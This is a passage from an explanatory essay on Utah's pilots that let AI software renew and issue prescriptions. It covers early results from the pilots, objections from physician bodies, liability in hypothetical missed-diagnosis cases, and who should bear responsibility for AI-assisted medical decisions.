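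Utah's waiver covers professional discipline but not compensation. The state won't act against Doctronic's software for practising without a licence, and it won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software decided. Injured patients can still sue the company, which must also cover any claims against the state agencies arising from the pilot. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks applicants to submit their insurance policy before the state negotiates an agreement.

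A state can't waive federal law, however. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The programme therefore depends partly on an FDA position that could change.

### Early results and the physicians' objections

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician thought the AI had gathered enough information for approval.

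The first physician's 91% rate of agreement is the better measure, because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, which could only raise the rate. A second opinion on the other 91% would probably have produced some new objections. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

Physicians also agreed with 69% of the referrals that the software made to them on clinical grounds, and thought the rest overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save patients time but make the earlier results less relevant, because physicians checked the system before it was changed.

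The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, states that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In August 2026 the programme was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every prescription, so its results up to then describe assistive use and can't show what happens when the software acts alone.

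In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that no one had consulted it. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness.

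The state refused to suspend the programme. In its reply, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed to the physician review of every renewal and said the company must show consistent safety before moving to the second phase. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

The clinical objection is reasonable, but it compares the software with a careful doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is typical, the software may ask patients more questions than many are asked now. The useful comparison is with ordinary renewals for similar patients, including how often each approach catches a problem, but the results so far don't include one. The complaint about consultation is harder to answer, because the board exists to judge this kind of risk.

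### Why a renewal is easier than a diagnosis

When Doctronic's software receives a renewal request, a clinician has already examined the patient, diagnosed the disease and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it for some time. The software only has to approve the renewal or refer it to a physician, which is a fairly safe option in uncertain cases. A diagnostic model has to choose among hundreds of conditions, some of which the patient's description won't suggest, and sending every uncertain case to a doctor would defeat the purpose of working alone.

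The two tasks can overlap, though. Nitroglycerin, which relieves angina, is on Doctronic's original list. If a man with stable angina asks for more because he now needs it every day, his request may be the first sign that his disease has become dangerous. Software that checks only whether the drug, dose and name match would approve it. Doctronic asks about symptoms to prevent this, but interpreting the answers requires some diagnosis. So the College's objection is strongest for drugs people take when symptoms appear, and weaker for something like a daily vitamin.

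Success with renewals would therefore be weak evidence for unsupervised diagnosis, because renewals don't test whether the software can recognise a new disease. Success would still be useful in showing that a state can define a narrow task, phase out review and watch for harm.

Utah is already moving closer to allowing AI diagnosis. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three new pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). Nolla Health's acne service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*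 (Bruce, 2026). The service has to decide whether the patient has acne, but *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (TechSpot, 2026) notes that it covers only mild to moderate cases, where a mistake is unlikely to be fatal.

The state also seems to be raising its standards. For another renewal pilot, in mental health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the AI in more than 98% of cases, and later more than 99%, before the department reduces review. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of both thresholds if the state counted agreement the same way.

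Other states may follow. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it had talked to regulators in Arizona, and that Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes for relaxing rules. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that Utah had about 40 further proposals to evaluate. It also outlines a possible licence for AI, in which the FDA would evaluate a system's training and the state would then monitor it through a "digital residency". Such a licence, which resembles the system Emanuel, Wachter and Bergman have proposed, would be a sounder basis for diagnosis than a series of one-year waivers.

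### One missed diagnosis, three ways

Suppose the woman with chest tightness has unstable angina. Nobody orders an ECG, and she has a heart attack two days later. Whom she can sue, and how easily, depends on the model's role in her care.

**Her doctor followed bad advice.** The model suggested reflux, and the doctor agreed and sent her home with antacids. In an American malpractice case, she would generally have to show that the doctor's care fell below that of a reasonably careful doctor, and that this caused her injury. The model's mistake would be a poor defence, because any doctor should know to ask about pain at rest and consider an ECG. The company could argue that it sold the software to a professional who was supposed to check its advice, as the FDA exemption assumes.

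The doctor would have a better defence if the error lay outside a generalist's knowledge. If the model misread a gene variant, for example, the doctor could argue that a reasonable generalist would have trusted it, particularly if most colleagues used it. The patient might then do better to sue the company, but American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product and is therefore subject to the stricter rules for defective products.

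**Her doctor rejected good advice.** This time the model listed unstable angina first and recommended an ECG, but the doctor was confident that she had reflux. The company bears little responsibility. The doctor may be in a worse position than without the model, because the record now contains a written warning that would be awkward to explain to a jury. The warning wouldn't prove negligence by itself, since models also raise many false alarms, and a doctor who had recorded a good reason for disagreeing could defend the decision.

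Doctors have a legal reason to accept any suggestion of more care, because a needless scan rarely leads to a lawsuit, while an ignored warning might. Fear of liability could therefore make them approve unnecessary tests that a model suggests, even though these are the errors they are best placed to catch.

No doctor was involved when the model told the patient that she had reflux, and she believed it. She would have to bring her claim against the company, or perhaps the clinic that offered the service. The company might reply that she never mentioned the pain at rest, that its terms of use exclude liability, or that she would have stayed at home whatever the model told her. It is also unsettled whether a court should compare the model with a careful doctor or with a careful software developer. The first standard seems fairer when a company offers to do a doctor's job, because the patient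 has given up the protection of a doctor's duty of care.

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), signed with Nolla, forbids the company to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The state also had Doctronic's terms revised to clarify liability.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. An injured patient won't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the software was defective and caused the harm. Courts may presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. This should help patients who used a model without a clinician, although the woman would still have to persuade the court that a correct answer would have sent her to hospital in time.

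A saved transcript would help in all three cases. It would show whether the model's questions covered pain at rest, what the patient answered and what the doctor saw. Without it, a patient who used the model alone might have no evidence of the model's responses.

### Must a person own the decision?

In their October 2026 commentary, Parsons and Rodman think compensation isn't enough. UVA Research News sets out their reasoning. Deciding how to treat someone means choosing which risks that person should accept, and there is often no single correct answer. Guidelines come from trials whose participants may differ from the patient in illnesses, circumstances or goals. Good medicine therefore sometimes departs from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation". A more accurate model can improve the information behind the decision, but it can't take responsibility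 for the outcome.

They also think responsibility improves decisions. A clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". One who expects to see the patient again will also consider how to preserve the relationship if things go badly.

The first part of the argument is convincing when a patient has to choose between risks. Suppose an elderly man with an irregular heartbeat falls often. A blood thinner would lower his risk of a stroke but make a fall more dangerous. He may care more about one risk than the other, and someone who knows him can help him decide. This part of the argument is much less convincing for the woman with chest tightness. Her goals hardly affect whether she needs an ECG, and if a model detected her angina more reliably than her doctor did, she would have little reason to prefer the doctor's sense of responsibility.

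Researchers could test the claim about better decisions. Fear of blame can make a doctor more careful, but it can also lead to needless scans, as in the second version of the woman's case. A model has nothing to lose, but a court can make the company behind it pay, a regulator can withdraw the product, and correcting the model once can protect every later patient. These are forms of accountability, but none of them involves sitting down with the man who falls and asking what he wants.

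Parsons and Rodman's argument concerns treatment, so it would allow a model to diagnose alone while a clinician decides the treatment. But telling a patient that she has reflux is also a decision not to treat her heart, so that division wouldn't justify letting the model send patients home.

### The supervisor who takes the blame

The more troubling objection is that a human supervisor may take the blame without having any control. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studied accidents involving automated systems, called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. A clinic could have a physician approve dozens of AI consultations an hour and then hold the physician responsible for any mistake.

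Parsons and Rodman anticipate this to some extent, writing that ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. By that standard, the named prescriber in Utah's later phases doesn't own the decision, because the software makes it and the doctor may never have spoken to the patient. The state's promise not to discipline that doctor is fair, since punishing someone for a decision they didn't make protects nobody. But because of that promise, patients can learn very little from the name about who is responsible.

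Physician approval under asynchronous oversight falls somewhere in between. In the g-AMIE case of the possible bleeding ulcer, a physician who overlooked the ibuprofen in the transcript would share the blame for what followed. But the company that designed the interview should answer for the missing information about black stools. If the physician missed the ibuprofen because the clinic allowed two minutes per case, the clinic should answer for that mistake too.

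Assigning responsibility according to control also gives each party a reason to improve the part it can change. It is fair to hold a physician responsible only if they have enough time to read the case, a way to contact the patient, and the freedom to reject the model's advice without missing a productivity target. If a service can't provide these, it would be more honest to call its model autonomous, test it as such, and hold the company responsible for the model's diagnoses.
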